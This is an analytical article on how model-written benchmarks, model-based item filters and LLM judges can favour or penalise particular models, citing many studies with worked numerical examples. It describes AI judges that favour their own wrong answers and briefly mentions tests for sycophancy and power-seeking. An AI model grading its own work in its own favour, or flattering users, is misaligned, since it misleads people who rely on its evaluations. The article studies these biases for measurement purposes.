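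One of the published pairs shows how differently a flaw can be interpreted. The user has misunderstood a paper on training models privately, and both assistants correct the same three mistakes. The good reply starts with the main correction, while the flawed reply, which is meant to be "disorganized", starts with a minor experimental detail and reaches the main point halfway through. Another model might label the flawed reply evasive, or find no flaw in it. The model that wrote it has already interpreted the flaw one way, and may well do the same when it takes the test.

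This also makes it harder to say that the answer keys are correct. Tang and colleagues reviewed a random 120 of the 703 pairs that could separate the models and judged 17 (14%) to be ambiguous or mislabelled. These faulty pairs were concentrated among the hardest. They later removed many of the hardest pairs, but nobody had reviewed most of the pairs that remained. Some of the writer's advantage may therefore come from doubtful keys. Rescoring both sets without the type of flaw would show how much of the advantage depends on the writer's understanding of the categories.

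If writing the test helps the model that wrote it and doesn't affect the others, the swap suggests that GPT-5.5's fair rank is around 7th and Opus 4.7's is around 11th. A test written by a third model could check that assumption.

### Tests with little or no advantage

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the DevBench tasks, about 600 each. Six of the nine test-takers were newer models from the same three developers. Kumarappan and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted whether a model would pass a task, given the model, the writer's developer, the programming language, the type of task and the length of the code. They added a term for cases where the writer and the test-taker had the same developer, and its effect was small and not statistically significant.

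They also ranked the models separately on each writer's tasks, and the rankings correlated at 0.91 or higher. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a few models can change places without lowering the correlation much. In RankJudge, the two rankings of all 21 models correlate at 0.917, even though the writers moved five and eight places. With only nine models, one could overtake two others and the correlation would still be 0.95.

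The regression is more informative because it uses about 3,600 results in which the writer and test-taker had the same developer. If chance differences between individual tasks were the main source of noise, an average advantage of three points would probably have shown up. But that average covers three developers, so a gain for one could offset a loss for another.

BenchBench, the set of model-written tests from Zheng and colleagues, shows no general advantage either. Across nine test suites, they describe family effects as usually modest. The English computer-science suite covers the most developers. The same rough correction for difficulty that removes Qwen's apparent disadvantage can be applied to all eight:

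| Developer's models | Raw gap on own items | How much easier those items were for all models | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | +2.6 | +1.5 | +1.1 |
| Qwen | −3.1 | −4.2 | +1.1 |
| DeepSeek | +0.7 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| Grok | +0.2 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Doubao | +1.5 | +1.3 | +0.2 |
| Gemini | +1.8 | +2.7 | −1.0 |
| Llama | +1.0 | +2.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude | −9.1 | −3.0 | −6.1 |

(The figures are in percentage points, and rounding accounts for small discrepancies.)

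Seven of the eight developers end up within about a point of zero. Claude has a remaining gap of six points, with a margin of error of about five, and one gap this large among eight developers would not be very surprising by chance alone. This evidence is too weak to conclude that Claude is bad at its own questions.

The suite may also have been too easy to reveal much favouritism. The models answered about 88% of the mechanically checked items correctly, which leaves little room for a model to score higher on items it wrote.

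In a looser comparison, *SHELF* had four language models identify the subjects of documents from many writers. Three were more accurate on documents from their own family than on the rest, by 0.1, 0.7 and 2.7 points, and the fourth was 5.3 points less accurate. These gaps are not corrected for difficulty. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) tests behaviour instead, with questions designed to draw out social bias. Models responded similarly whichever family had written the questions, and were no more likely to give highly biased answers to questions from a related model.

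### A near-zero index that may hide an early advantage

*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (Yoa, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) also reports almost no family bias, but its data are less clear. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote 700 items in which something is wrong with a text. For example, the test-taker might have to find a sentence that strays off topic or contradicts the others. Twelve models took all four tests.

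The bias index is the average score of the writer's family on a test minus the average score of the other models. It was −0.5 for GPT, −0.2 for Gemini, +2.0 for Claude and −0.6 for Llama. The index does not correct for ability, so a strong family will get a positive value even on a fair test. The published values match a calculation that uses only seven of the twelve models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the only Claude model among the seven, and it had the highest average score across the four tests, which could account for the +2.0.

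A larger problem is that the model writing each item also tried to solve it. Each time it succeeded, it had to write a harder version, until it failed or ran out of attempts. The final test therefore contains many items that the model itself got wrong, which could cancel any advantage it had at the start.

Yoa and colleagues published scores for the items before and after this step. Each of the four models that wrote items also took the items written by the other three, so comparing only these four cancels out differences in model ability and item difficulty. On the first versions, models scored an average of 1.6 points higher on their own items than on each other's. On the final versions, they scored an average of 0.5 points lower on their own.

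Żatuchin's reassignment test can also be applied to the first versions. Of the 24 ways to match four test-takers with four writers, the true one gives the largest advantage, so p = 1/24, or about 0.04, the lowest value possible with four models. This is only suggestive, because there are so few models and the test was chosen after the results were known, but it is consistent with a small advantage that the later steps removed. If so, the final index of about zero reflects the whole procedure and does not show that the writers' questions were neutral to begin with.

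### What might explain the different results

The four main studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Did models take items they had written? | What the writer started from | What counts as a correct response | Advantage for the writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Yes | Documents | The right conversation, turn and type of flaw | Five and eight places |
| Yoa and colleagues | Yes | Assigned subjects and types of error | The right sentence, option or yes/no answer | +1.6 points at first, −0.5 at the end |
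| Zheng and colleagues | Yes | Outlines of a field, with sample questions | Mostly an exact match with the key | None overall |
| Kumarappan and colleagues | No, only newer models from the same developers | Task types from real programming | Code that passes hidden checks | Small and not significant |

In RankJudge, the advantage seems limited to the exact model that wrote the test and not shared by its developer's models in general. The 19 other test-takers included four more OpenAI models and two more Claude models. The rank correlation for these 19 is too high for any of them to have moved more than four places relative to the rest, and most must have moved much less. DevBench tested only models related to the writers, so its result is compatible with a large advantage for the writer itself.

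But a model does not always have an advantage on items it wrote. In BenchBench's computer-science suite, the only Claude, Grok and Doubao models that took the test had also written items for it, and their corrected gaps were −6.1, +0.5 and +0.2 points.

The models that wrote DevBench were also older than the models tested on it. GPT-4o and GPT-5.5 share a developer, but their training differs, and their habits and gaps in knowledge may differ too. This would make favouritism less likely. No one has tested this explanation by having old and new models from one developer write the same kind of item.

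How answers are scored may matter more. DevBench runs the code and gives credit to any program that passes the hidden checks, so guessing what the writer had in mind helps a model only if the task description is unclear. In RankJudge, the model has to sort a flaw into one of seven categories, some of which overlap. The items from Yoa and colleagues are in between, because they also contain planted errors, but the test-taker usually only has to pick one of a few sentences or options. The size of the advantage in the three studies fits this order, but attributing it to scoring is an interpretation, since none of them changed the scoring while keeping the writers and items the same.

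Human review could have helped in DevBench, where two people checked every task. They rejected code that looked too much like a textbook, which may have removed some of the writing models' stylistic habits. They would have had more difficulty noticing what a model had failed to ask about, because such gaps are hard to see when reviewing tasks one at a time. Kumarappan and colleagues did not compare favouritism before and after the review, so its effect is unknown.

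In RankJudge, the advantage was large even though both writers worked from the same pool of documents. Documents fix the subject of a conversation but leave the writer free to decide how a flaw should look. DevBench constrained the task itself. It used records of real programming to study how developers use code completion, chose six types of task that models often got wrong, and had every writer produce the same mix, so a writer that was weak at one type could not leave it out.

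## Validity filters that depend on the model being tested

DevBench relied on people to reject bad tasks, but many model-written tests use a model for at least the first round of rejection. If that model or a closely related one is then tested, the filter can change its score even when every answer in the key is correct.

### Three kinds of filter

An agreement filter has a model answer each item and keeps the item if the answer matches the key. A mismatch may mean that the key is wrong or the question is unclear, but an item with a wrong key is kept if the model makes the same mistake. A difficulty filter discards items that a model answers correctly, because easy items do little to separate good models. A review filter asks a model whether each item is well posed, often showing it the key as well.

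Agreement filters raise the score of the model that does the filtering, and difficulty filters lower it. Suppose models A and B take a test of 1,000 items. Both solve 600, each alone solves another 100, and neither solves the remaining 200, so both score 70% on the full test. An agreement filter that uses A keeps the 700 items A solved. A then scores 100%, and B scores 600/700, or 86%. A difficulty filter that uses A keeps the 300 items A failed. A then scores 0%, and B, which solves 100 of them, scores 33%.

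These extremes assume that A gives the same answers every time. Models usually run with some randomness, so an item that A solved during filtering may have been a lucky guess, and one it failed may have been a slip. Suppose that each model has a 90% chance of solving the items it solves in the example and a 10% chance on the others, with fresh, independent answers at every attempt. Both models then average 66% before filtering, and the filters do less damage:

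| Filter | Fixed answers: items kept | A | B | Fresh answers: items kept | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 70% | 70% | 1,000 | 66% | 66% |
| Keep what A solves | 700 | 100% | 86% | 660 | 86% | 77% |
| Discard what A solves | 300 | 0% | 33% | 340 | 26% | 45% |
| Discard what A solves ten times out of ten | 300 | 0% | 33% | 756 | 58% | 62% |

The gap between A and B also depends on how strict the rule is. If a single correct answer from A is enough to discard an item, A scores 19 points below B. If an item is discarded only when A answers it correctly ten times in a row, the gap is about 4 points, because A makes at least one error on most of the items it usually solves, and those items stay in the test.

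A difficulty filter can also rewrite easy items instead of discarding them, as Yoa and colleagues did.

### Behavioural tests that models wrote and filtered

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere published 154 test sets in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. To test for a trait such as a desire for power, they had a language model write statements that someone with the trait would or would not make. A model then estimated how well each statement fitted its intended label, and the researchers kept the statements with the most confident estimates. They then asked Anthropic's own models whether they would make each statement themselves. Crowdworkers rated the items as highly relevant and agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels.

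The label in such a test marks the answer that shows the trait, which isn't necessarily a correct answer. Keeping confidently labelled statements therefore doesn't raise the filtering model's score in the way the worked example describes. It does favour statements that are clear-cut to one developer's model, and that developer's other models may well classify them the same way. The crowdworkers' agreement shows that people also classify them that way, but not how other developers' models would respond.

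Other models did respond differently on tests of sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's stated views back to them. Perez and colleagues found that larger models were more sycophantic, even before any training on human feedback. In 2023, a LessWrong author who writes as nostalgebraist put the sycophancy questions to OpenAI's base models, which also had no such training, and found little sycophancy at any size. This doesn't show that the filter caused the difference, since the models differed in many other ways.

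In a safety test, an agreement filter can raise scores directly. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, keeps only the harmful questions that at least two of five model families refuse to answer. Refusing is the safe response, so the filter selects questions on which those families do well. Claude Sonnet 4 both filtered the questions and took the test, and one of the paper's checks is whether it scores higher than Claude models that took no part in the filtering. The comparison is sensible, but a higher score could also mean that Claude Sonnet 4 is more cautious than the other Claude models. Scoring the same models on the questions that the filter removed would separate the effect of the filter from a difference in caution.

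### Removing what one model can solve

Adversarial filtering removes the test items that are easy for a particular model. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied it in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, using 18 models that are now very old. They partly trained a model on a task, fitted many simple classifiers to its internal representations of the items, and removed the items that most of the classifiers got right. They repeated this until few items were left to remove. They then tested all 18 models, fully trained on the task in separate runs, on the filtered set.

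Stronger filters made the tests harder for almost every model. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. But a filter hurt a model most when both were built on the same pretrained model. These models dropped several places in the ranking and none rose, apart from the weakest, which had little room to fall. The filtering and tested versions came from separate training runs, so the penalty extends to models closely related to the filter.

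The rankings also changed from filter to filter when the models were unrelated. Phang and colleagues suggest that this was partly chance, because the hardest filters compressed all the scores into a narrow range. Their more worrying finding for test builders is that human annotators had disagreed more about the items left by stronger filters. A difficulty filter doesn't separate hard items from ambiguous or mislabelled ones, so it keeps both.

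For *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025), Google researchers made 23 reasoning tasks harder until two Gemini models each scored below 70% on every task. The difficulty of the tasks therefore depended on how those models solved them. In one task, lengthening the logical expressions had no effect because the model solved them by writing a line of Python. The researchers then replaced some of the "true" and "false" terms with sentences, such as one about the capital of Canada. If the model hadn't used code, they might have stopped earlier and left the task easy for models that do.

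Kazemi and colleagues warn that the test may not allow a fair comparison between the two Gemini models and others. They expect newer versions of Gemini to remove the problem, but the results of Phang and colleagues suggest that related models can inherit some of the penalty. The scores show no obvious sign of a large penalty. The Gemini reasoning model used for calibration scored 20.2%, well behind OpenAI's o3-mini at 44.8% but ahead of DeepSeek R1 at 6.8%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash came first among the general-purpose models. The adjustment applied to whole tasks, which was probably milder than removing single questions. The size of any penalty is unknown without scores from before the hardening.

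Using several models as filters spreads the penalty among them. *HeurekaBench* (2026), a test for AI research assistants, discards multiple-choice questions that both GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet answer correctly, to stop agents relying on knowledge from training. If A and B filtered the 1,000 items this way and repeated their answers when tested, 400 items would remain and each model would score 25%. The filter would be fair between A and B, but a third model that also scored 70% before filtering, and whose correct answers were statistically independent of theirs, would still score about 70%.

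*APEX-Accounting* (2026) filtered its candidate tasks with three models from the leading developers, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tasks were grouped into "worlds", and the test consists of the ten worlds on which the three models had the lowest average scores. Selecting whole worlds by average score biases the test less than discarding every task that one model solves, but a model from a fourth developer would still have a small advantage over these three.

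### A filter that hides the question

Many tests use blind filters, which are meant to remove items that a model can answer without the information it is supposed to use. These are also difficulty filters, but they can affect the final scores much less. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) applied a blind filter to 11,990 multiple-choice questions from Ukraine's examination for judges. People wrote the questions and the answer key, so any favouritism must come from the filter.

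Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the four options for each question, eight times in random order, and discarded the question if Haiku picked the right option at least five times. This left 8,128 questions. Haiku's blind score on them was 20.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so judged by Haiku alone, the options no longer gave away the answers. But GPT-5.6 still picked the right option on 51.5% of them without seeing the question, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on 32.0%. Most other models were close to chance. The filter had removed only the clues that Haiku could use, which left many that a stronger model could use.

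Among 12 other models, those that agreed more often with Haiku's blind choices tended to have a larger drop in blind score from the discarded questions to the kept ones (correlation 0.89). Without one model that chose option A 92% of the time, the correlation is 0.58.

For the results of the exam itself, what matters is how the models do when they can see the question. The published scores allow a comparison that Ovcharov doesn't make:

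| Model | Kept questions | Discarded questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 (the filter) | 57.5% | 80.5% | 23 points |
| Nova Pro | 58.0% | 73.9% | 16 points |
| Qwen3 32B | 55.2% | 72.0% | 17 points |
| Pixtral Large | 54.8% | 71.8% | 17 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.0% | 79.0% | 25 points |

The four comparison models did about as well as Haiku on the kept questions. On average, they scored 19 points lower on the kept questions than on the discarded ones, while Haiku scored 23 points lower. Because the filter discarded only a third of the questions, this four-point difference would lower Haiku's score on the final test by about 1.4 points. With 400 kept and 200 discarded questions in the sample, the difference could easily be due to chance. A blind filter seems to do little harm to the score of the model that does the filtering, as long as that model can answer from the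 question and doesn't have to guess.

### Asking a model to review the items

Using a model to review test questions doesn't inherently raise or lower that model's score, because judging a question isn't the same as solving it. *AutoCodeBench* (Chou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows how one such filter affected five models' scores. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the programming problems. A small DeepSeek model then attempted each problem ten times, and the researchers discarded those it solved every time. Finally, DeepSeek-R1 reviewed each remaining problem and its tests, checking, for example, whether the tests required something that the problem didn't mention.

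| Test-taker | All problems | After removing easy ones | After review | Relative rise from review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.4 | 31.6 | 38.7 | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.9 | 28.7 | 36.2 | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 47.1 | 25.7 | 31.6 | 23% |
| o3 | 46.4 | 28.1 | 34.9 | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 39.9 | 17.1 | 22.0 | 29% |

DeepSeek-R1 gained the most points from its own review, 7.5 compared with 4.9 to 7.1 for the other models, and Chou and colleagues see this as a sign of some bias. In relative terms, however, its rise is in the middle of the range. If the review removed only broken problems that no model could solve, every score would rise by the same proportion. Removing a fifth of the problems, for example, would raise each score by 25%. The actual rises are all fairly close to that, so most of the apparent favouritism could come from removing broken problems.

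The difficulty filter had no clear family effect either. The two DeepSeek test-takers lost 21.4 and 20.2 points, Gemini lost 19.8 and Qwen lost 22.8. o3 was the exception, losing only 18.3 points and moving ahead of DeepSeek-V3. The filtering model was much weaker than the test-takers, and an item was removed only if that model succeeded ten times out of ten, the mildest rule in the worked example.

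Chou and colleagues deliberately chose a DeepSeek model for this step, hoping that its penalty would offset any advantage from DeepSeek's writing and reviewing. Opposite biases cancel out only if they are about the same size and affect the same models. The filter could penalise one DeepSeek model while the writing helps another.

A review filter can also end up selecting questions whose answer key the reviewing model agrees with. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such a filter for questions that appear to be training data for a model that searches the web. A model is given each question with its answer and rejects the question if it judges the answer invalid. The developers also collect other answers that models commonly give, and drop the question if a model picks one of these over the answer in the key. This should catch many wrong keys, but it may also remove questions whose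 correct answer is surprising and whose wrong answer is common among models. In a test set, removing those questions would raise the score of every model that makes the common mistake.

One simple check is to compare the share of each writer model's items that pass the filter. For DevBench, Kumarappan and colleagues kept 87.3% of GPT-4o's tasks, 87.9% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 88.0% of DeepSeek-V3's after automatic checks and human review. These similar rates show that the process didn't reject one writer's tasks wholesale, but it could still have removed, for example, the tasks on which one writer's model family scored lowest.

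### SOMA: the writer is also a filter

In *SOMA*, the test of body movements in first-person video, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 3,928 candidate questions, helped filter them and later took the finished test. For the blind filter, it tried to answer the questions without the video, as did GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B and InternVL3-78B. The researchers removed the 1,801 questions (45.9%) that at least two of the four models got right. Human reviewers accepted, changed or deleted the rest.

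Gemini writes the questions and is also one of the solvers used to filter them. The researchers present this as a safeguard because it removes questions that Gemini can guess, but a question is removed only if a second solver guesses it too. A question therefore stays if its wording contains a clue that only Gemini recognises, and such a clue would favour Gemini.

The filter can also lower Gemini's score. If four solvers guessed at random on questions with four options each, the filter would remove 26% of the questions. Each solver would have guessed correctly on one in seven of the remaining questions. If Gemini 2.5 Flash can't work out the answer from the video and repeats its earlier guess, it would be right about 14% of the time on these questions, 11 points below the 25% expected from a guessing model that wasn't used in the filtering. The real solvers did better than random guessing,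 and their guesses were probably correlated, so the true penalty could be larger or smaller.

Haiku lost little in the Ukrainian exam because it could often answer properly once it saw the question. Models have more reason to guess on SOMA, where even the best of the 37 tested scored only 50.0%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 34.8%, compared with 46.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Flash may be the weaker model, or the filter may have lowered its score by several points, perhaps after its role as writer had raised it. The other three solvers did not take the final test, so they can't be compared with Flash. Scoring Flash and several outside models on the removed questions, this time with the video, would give an estimate of the filter's effect. Measuring the writer's advantage would require a second set of questions written by another model.

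The filter also changed what the test covers. It removed 62.4% of the questions about body posture but only 30.8% of those about what happens after a repeated event. A model that is good at recognising posture therefore has fewer chances to show it.

### TimeSeriesExamAgent: surface checks and two student models

Gwiazda, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSeriesExamAgent*, try to limit circularity by leaving fewer decisions to the reviewing model. Their system generates multiple-choice questions about data that change over time, such as heart recordings and share prices. Claude Sonnet 4 writes templates, which are short programs that select data, compute the correct option and produce as many questions as needed. The researchers exclude Anthropic's models from the comparison, which removes the most direct source of self-bias.

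GPT-4o reviews each template only for relevance, ambiguity and whether answering requires the data. It doesn't check whether the answer is correct, so its own solution can't influence the key, but the key also remains unchecked at this stage. One published template asks whether a share price shows strong momentum. To produce the key, the program combines three measurements with weights of 40%, 30% and 30%, and in most cases labels the trend strong if the total reaches 0.7 and the longest run in one direction is at least five days. The test-taker sees neither the weights nor the thresholds, so a reasonable analyst could disagree with the key, and a surface check wouldn't reveal the problem.

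The last filter uses two "student" models, GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-4o mini. Both answer three questions from each template, and the system discards the template if GPT-4o mini does better. Gwiazda and colleagues argue that this cannot favour any test-taker, because it only removes templates on which the weaker model beats the stronger one. But GPT-4o also takes the final test, and the filter removes templates on which it does unusually badly without doing the same for any other test-taker.

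Three questions per template is also a very small sample. If both students had a 50% chance on every question, the supposedly weaker one would come out ahead 34% of the time, so the rule would discard about a third of sound templates. GPT-4o would average 62% on the three questions used to check each surviving template, but only by luck, so its average would return to 50% on new questions from the same templates. Only real differences between templates would carry over into the final test.

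GPT-4o came fifth of six in the final results, with an average of 44.0%, so the advantage is unlikely to be large. Measuring its exact size would require a rerun with another pair of students. The researchers did replace Claude with DeepSeek V3.2 as the writer, and a panel of models rated the questions similar in quality, but those ratings do not show whether the test-takers' scores would change.

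The student filter keeps templates on which all models do badly, since these may be difficult, but a wrong answer key can also make every model do badly. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) also uses the pattern of models' scores to accept tests. Engineers rated 6 of 30 sampled tasks as poor, mostly because the descriptions were unclear or incomplete. A filter based on scores can't detect such faults when they lower every model's score alike.

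A filter can avoid relying on the test-takers' answers by checking each item against its source. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a test of agents that use software tools, builds each task from a recorded run and checks whether that run achieves everything the task demands. It flagged 104 of 750 tasks. Leaving these out raised every model's score by about six points but did not change the ranking.

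## Judges that prefer their own answers

A script can mark a multiple-choice test, but essays, summaries and chatbot replies need a judge. If the judge is a language model that also takes the test, it grades its own answers, and its score may be too high even when the items are sound and were filtered fairly.

### Two ways to grade, and why winning proves little

In single-answer grading, the judge scores one response at a time, for example from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two responses to the same question and picks the better one or, in some studies, declares a tie. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, favour pairwise comparison because people and models notice specific differences more easily when the responses are side by side.

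A judge's choice between two responses can depend on which comes first. When Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) swapped the order of two news summaries in *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%. Researchers therefore usually have the judge compare each pair twice, once in each order, and either average the two results or treat a contradiction as a tie.

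Suppose a judge compares its own answers with another model's on 100 questions and picks its own 85 times. This alone is no evidence of bias, because its answers may really be better. A proper test needs an outside measure of quality, such as human votes or a known correct answer. It then compares how the judge treats its own answers with how it treats other models' answers of the same quality. If S is the judge's score, q is the quality and E stands for an average, self-preference is

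E[S | own answer, q] − E[S | another model's answer, q]

In the example, suppose the judge's answers were in fact better on 80 of the 100 questions. It picked its own answer on 75 of those 80 and on 10 of the other 20. Its win rate is then 5 points too high, because it gave itself 10 undeserved wins and missed 5 deserved ones. More generally, let a be the share of questions on which the judge's answer is better, m the chance that it picks its own answer on those questions, and u the chance that it picks its own answer when that answer is worse. The excess is

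(1 − a)u − a(1 − m)

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) gives this breakdown. Only the first term contains undeserved credit, so recent studies focus on u. In the example, u is 10/20, or 50%.

### Early evidence for recognition and familiarity

Panickssery and colleagues asked whether judges prefer their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarised 2,000 news articles that already had human-written summaries. Each model then compared pairs of unlabelled summaries, one of them its own, and answered separately which was better and which it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time. The models also preferred their own summaries, most strongly over the human-written ones.

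Quality explained only part of GPT-4's preference for its own summaries. In 900 comparisons, twenty people chose GPT-4's summaries over GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and over Llama 2's 63%. GPT-4 favoured its own summaries by much more.

The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to recognise their own summaries, which both models then did more than 90% of the time. The better a trained version recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear. It held when the training and test articles came from different news sources. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as judging length or counting vowels, showed the same relationship. The trained versions did not write better summaries. On average, judges gave their summaries a preference score of 0.46 against the original models' summaries, where 0.5 would mean no difference.

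This suggests that recognition causes preference, but doesn't prove it. For both questions, the model saw two summaries and chose between two options. Hundreds of examples had taught the model to pick its own summary, and it may have kept doing so when the question changed from authorship to quality.

GPT-4 also recognised its own summaries only when it had two to compare. When it saw one summary at a time, it put the probability that it was the author at about 4% on average for its own summaries and about 20% for Llama 2's. Recognition is therefore a weak explanation for self-preference in single-answer grading, at least for GPT-4.

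Wataoka and colleagues proposed that judges prefer familiar text, whoever wrote it. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. The model assigns a probability p to each token (a word or part of a word), given the text before it. For a text of N tokens, perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p)

A perplexity of 5 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because the model generated it by choosing tokens to which it assigned high probability.

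The data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies. Four of the six models with available perplexities favoured low-perplexity replies clearly more than the human voters did. For most of the six, whether a reply was their own made little difference once perplexity was taken into account. This is good evidence for familiarity as the explanation in those models, but they were small and are now very old. Perplexities were not available for GPT-4, the judge with the strongest apparent self-preference.

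The size of GPT-4's bias depends heavily on how it is measured. Voters preferred GPT-4's reply in 1,960 of 2,238 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed with them in 94.5% of those pairs. In the 278 pairs where voters preferred the other reply, GPT-4 agreed with them in 42.5%. Wataoka and colleagues subtract the second figure from the first to get a bias of 0.520, on a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 is the maximum.

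But GPT-4 picked its own reply in 89.9% of all the pairs, and the voters picked it in 87.6%, so its win rate was only 2.3 points too high. Its 160 undeserved wins were largely offset by 108 deserved wins that it missed. The 0.520 is high partly because GPT-4's replies were usually better. An impartial judge that noticed this and chose GPT-4's reply in close cases would also make most of its mistakes in GPT-4's favour.

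Some of the 278 verdicts also look like matters of taste. In one, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see the objects around the user, while GPT-3.5 simply gave a list. The voter preferred GPT-3.5's reply, and GPT-4 preferred its own.

### Deserved and harmful preference

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used questions with known answers, which avoid disputes about taste: 500 mathematics problems, 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions and a set of programming problems. Eleven open-weight judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families each compared their own answers with those of the same seven opponents, from the small Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. The judges saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

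The main results concern questions where exactly one of the two answers is correct. Chen and colleagues calculate two figures for them:

- the deserved share: of the times the judge picks its own answer, how often that answer is correct
- the harmful rate: of the times the judge's own answer is wrong and the opponent's is correct, how often the judge still picks its own

A model's deserved share and harmful rate can both be high. On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B had a deserved share of 97% and a harmful rate of 86%. If a model answers 95 of 100 such questions correctly, and picks its own answer on 93 of those and on 4 of the other 5, its deserved share is 93/97, or 96%, and its harmful rate is 4/5, or 80%. A strong model usually favours its own answer when that answer is wrong, but this happens too seldom to lower its deserved share much.

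Across the eleven judges, models that answered more questions correctly also judged more accurately, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on the three tasks. These models preferred their own answers more often, mostly because those answers were correct. But they also tended to have higher harmful rates, especially in mathematics and factual knowledge. The 86% is a rough figure. It is an average over seven opponents, and the rate for five of them is exactly 100%, probably because each involves only a few questions.

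On the factual questions, judges picked their own wrong answer over a correct one from Llama-3.2-1B in 86% of cases on average, but over a correct one from GPT-4o in only 26%. The rate would not vary so much if judges simply recognised and favoured their own text. A more likely explanation is that GPT-4o argued for its correct answers more convincingly, while Llama-3.2-1B sometimes reached the right option by luck or with a poor explanation.

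Chen and colleagues also tested whether judges do better if they reason before giving a verdict. Five of the judges first gave a verdict with no reasoning, then with a short step-by-step explanation. For long reasoning, the researchers used models that DeepSeek had built from similar Llama and Qwen models by training them on the output of its R1 reasoning model. The average harmful rates were:

| Task | No reasoning | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
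|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50% | 29% | 22% |
| Factual knowledge | 66% | 54% | 49% |

Reasoning helped on both tasks, but it helped more in mathematics, where a judge can find an error by redoing the calculation. The comparison between no reasoning and short reasoning is more reliable because both use the same model. The long-reasoning judges were different models and graded a different set of answers, their own, so the last column doesn't isolate the effect of longer reasoning.

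### Would the judge prefer any wrong answer?

A judge that got a question wrong may not know the correct answer. It might then pick a wrong answer over a correct one even if another model had written the wrong one. A high harmful rate can therefore reflect poor judgement on hard questions rather than favouritism.

Roytburg and colleagues test for self-preference by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's. They find a question that the judge got wrong and an opponent got right, and record how likely the judge is to vote for its own answer. They then have the judge compare the same correct answer with a wrong one from a third model. The difference between the two probabilities is the judge's extra preference for its own answer. For example, if the judge gives its own wrong answer 60% and the other wrong answer 50%, only 10 percentage points can count as self-preference.

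They applied this baseline to reproductions of four earlier studies, including those of Chen and Panickssery, with 16 models and 37,448 evaluation pairs. The baseline accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. About half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant, and 44% of the experiments showed no bias or a bias against the judge's own answers.

The average hides large differences between models. The Qwen2.5 models on the factual questions show a clear pattern:

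| Judge | Support for its own wrong answer | Support for another model's wrong answer | Extra preference for its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.9% | 51.1% | 2.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.8% | 42.5% | 10.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60.0% | 47.1% | 12.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.6% | 50.5% | 17.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 points |

(The middle column comes from subtracting the published difference from the published support for the judge's own answer.)

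Seven of the eleven judges still showed significant self-preference on these questions and seven did on the programming problems, but only two did in mathematics. The extra preference grows steadily with model size. In the reproduced tests of open-ended instructions, Qwen models with 3 billion parameters or fewer had no extra preference, while the 32B model had an extra preference of 11.9 points. The average reduction of 90% is therefore a poor guide for someone who plans to use a strong model as the judge.

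Part of what remains might still not be favouritism, because a strong model's wrong answers are probably more convincing than a weak model's. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by limiting the comparison to models that gave the same wrong answer as the judge and, separately, to models of similar overall ability. The results were consistent with the main ones but less precise, so differences in ability are unlikely to explain the whole remainder.

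The same weakness affects the reproduction of Panickssery and colleagues' summary experiment more seriously. When GPT-5 decided which summaries were better, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 appeared to favour other models' inferior summaries over their own by 18 to 23 points. But "inferior" here only means that GPT-5 preferred the other summary, and the baseline treats a narrow loss the same as a bad one. The result removes much of the support for the original finding, but it is poor evidence that these models were biased against their own summaries.

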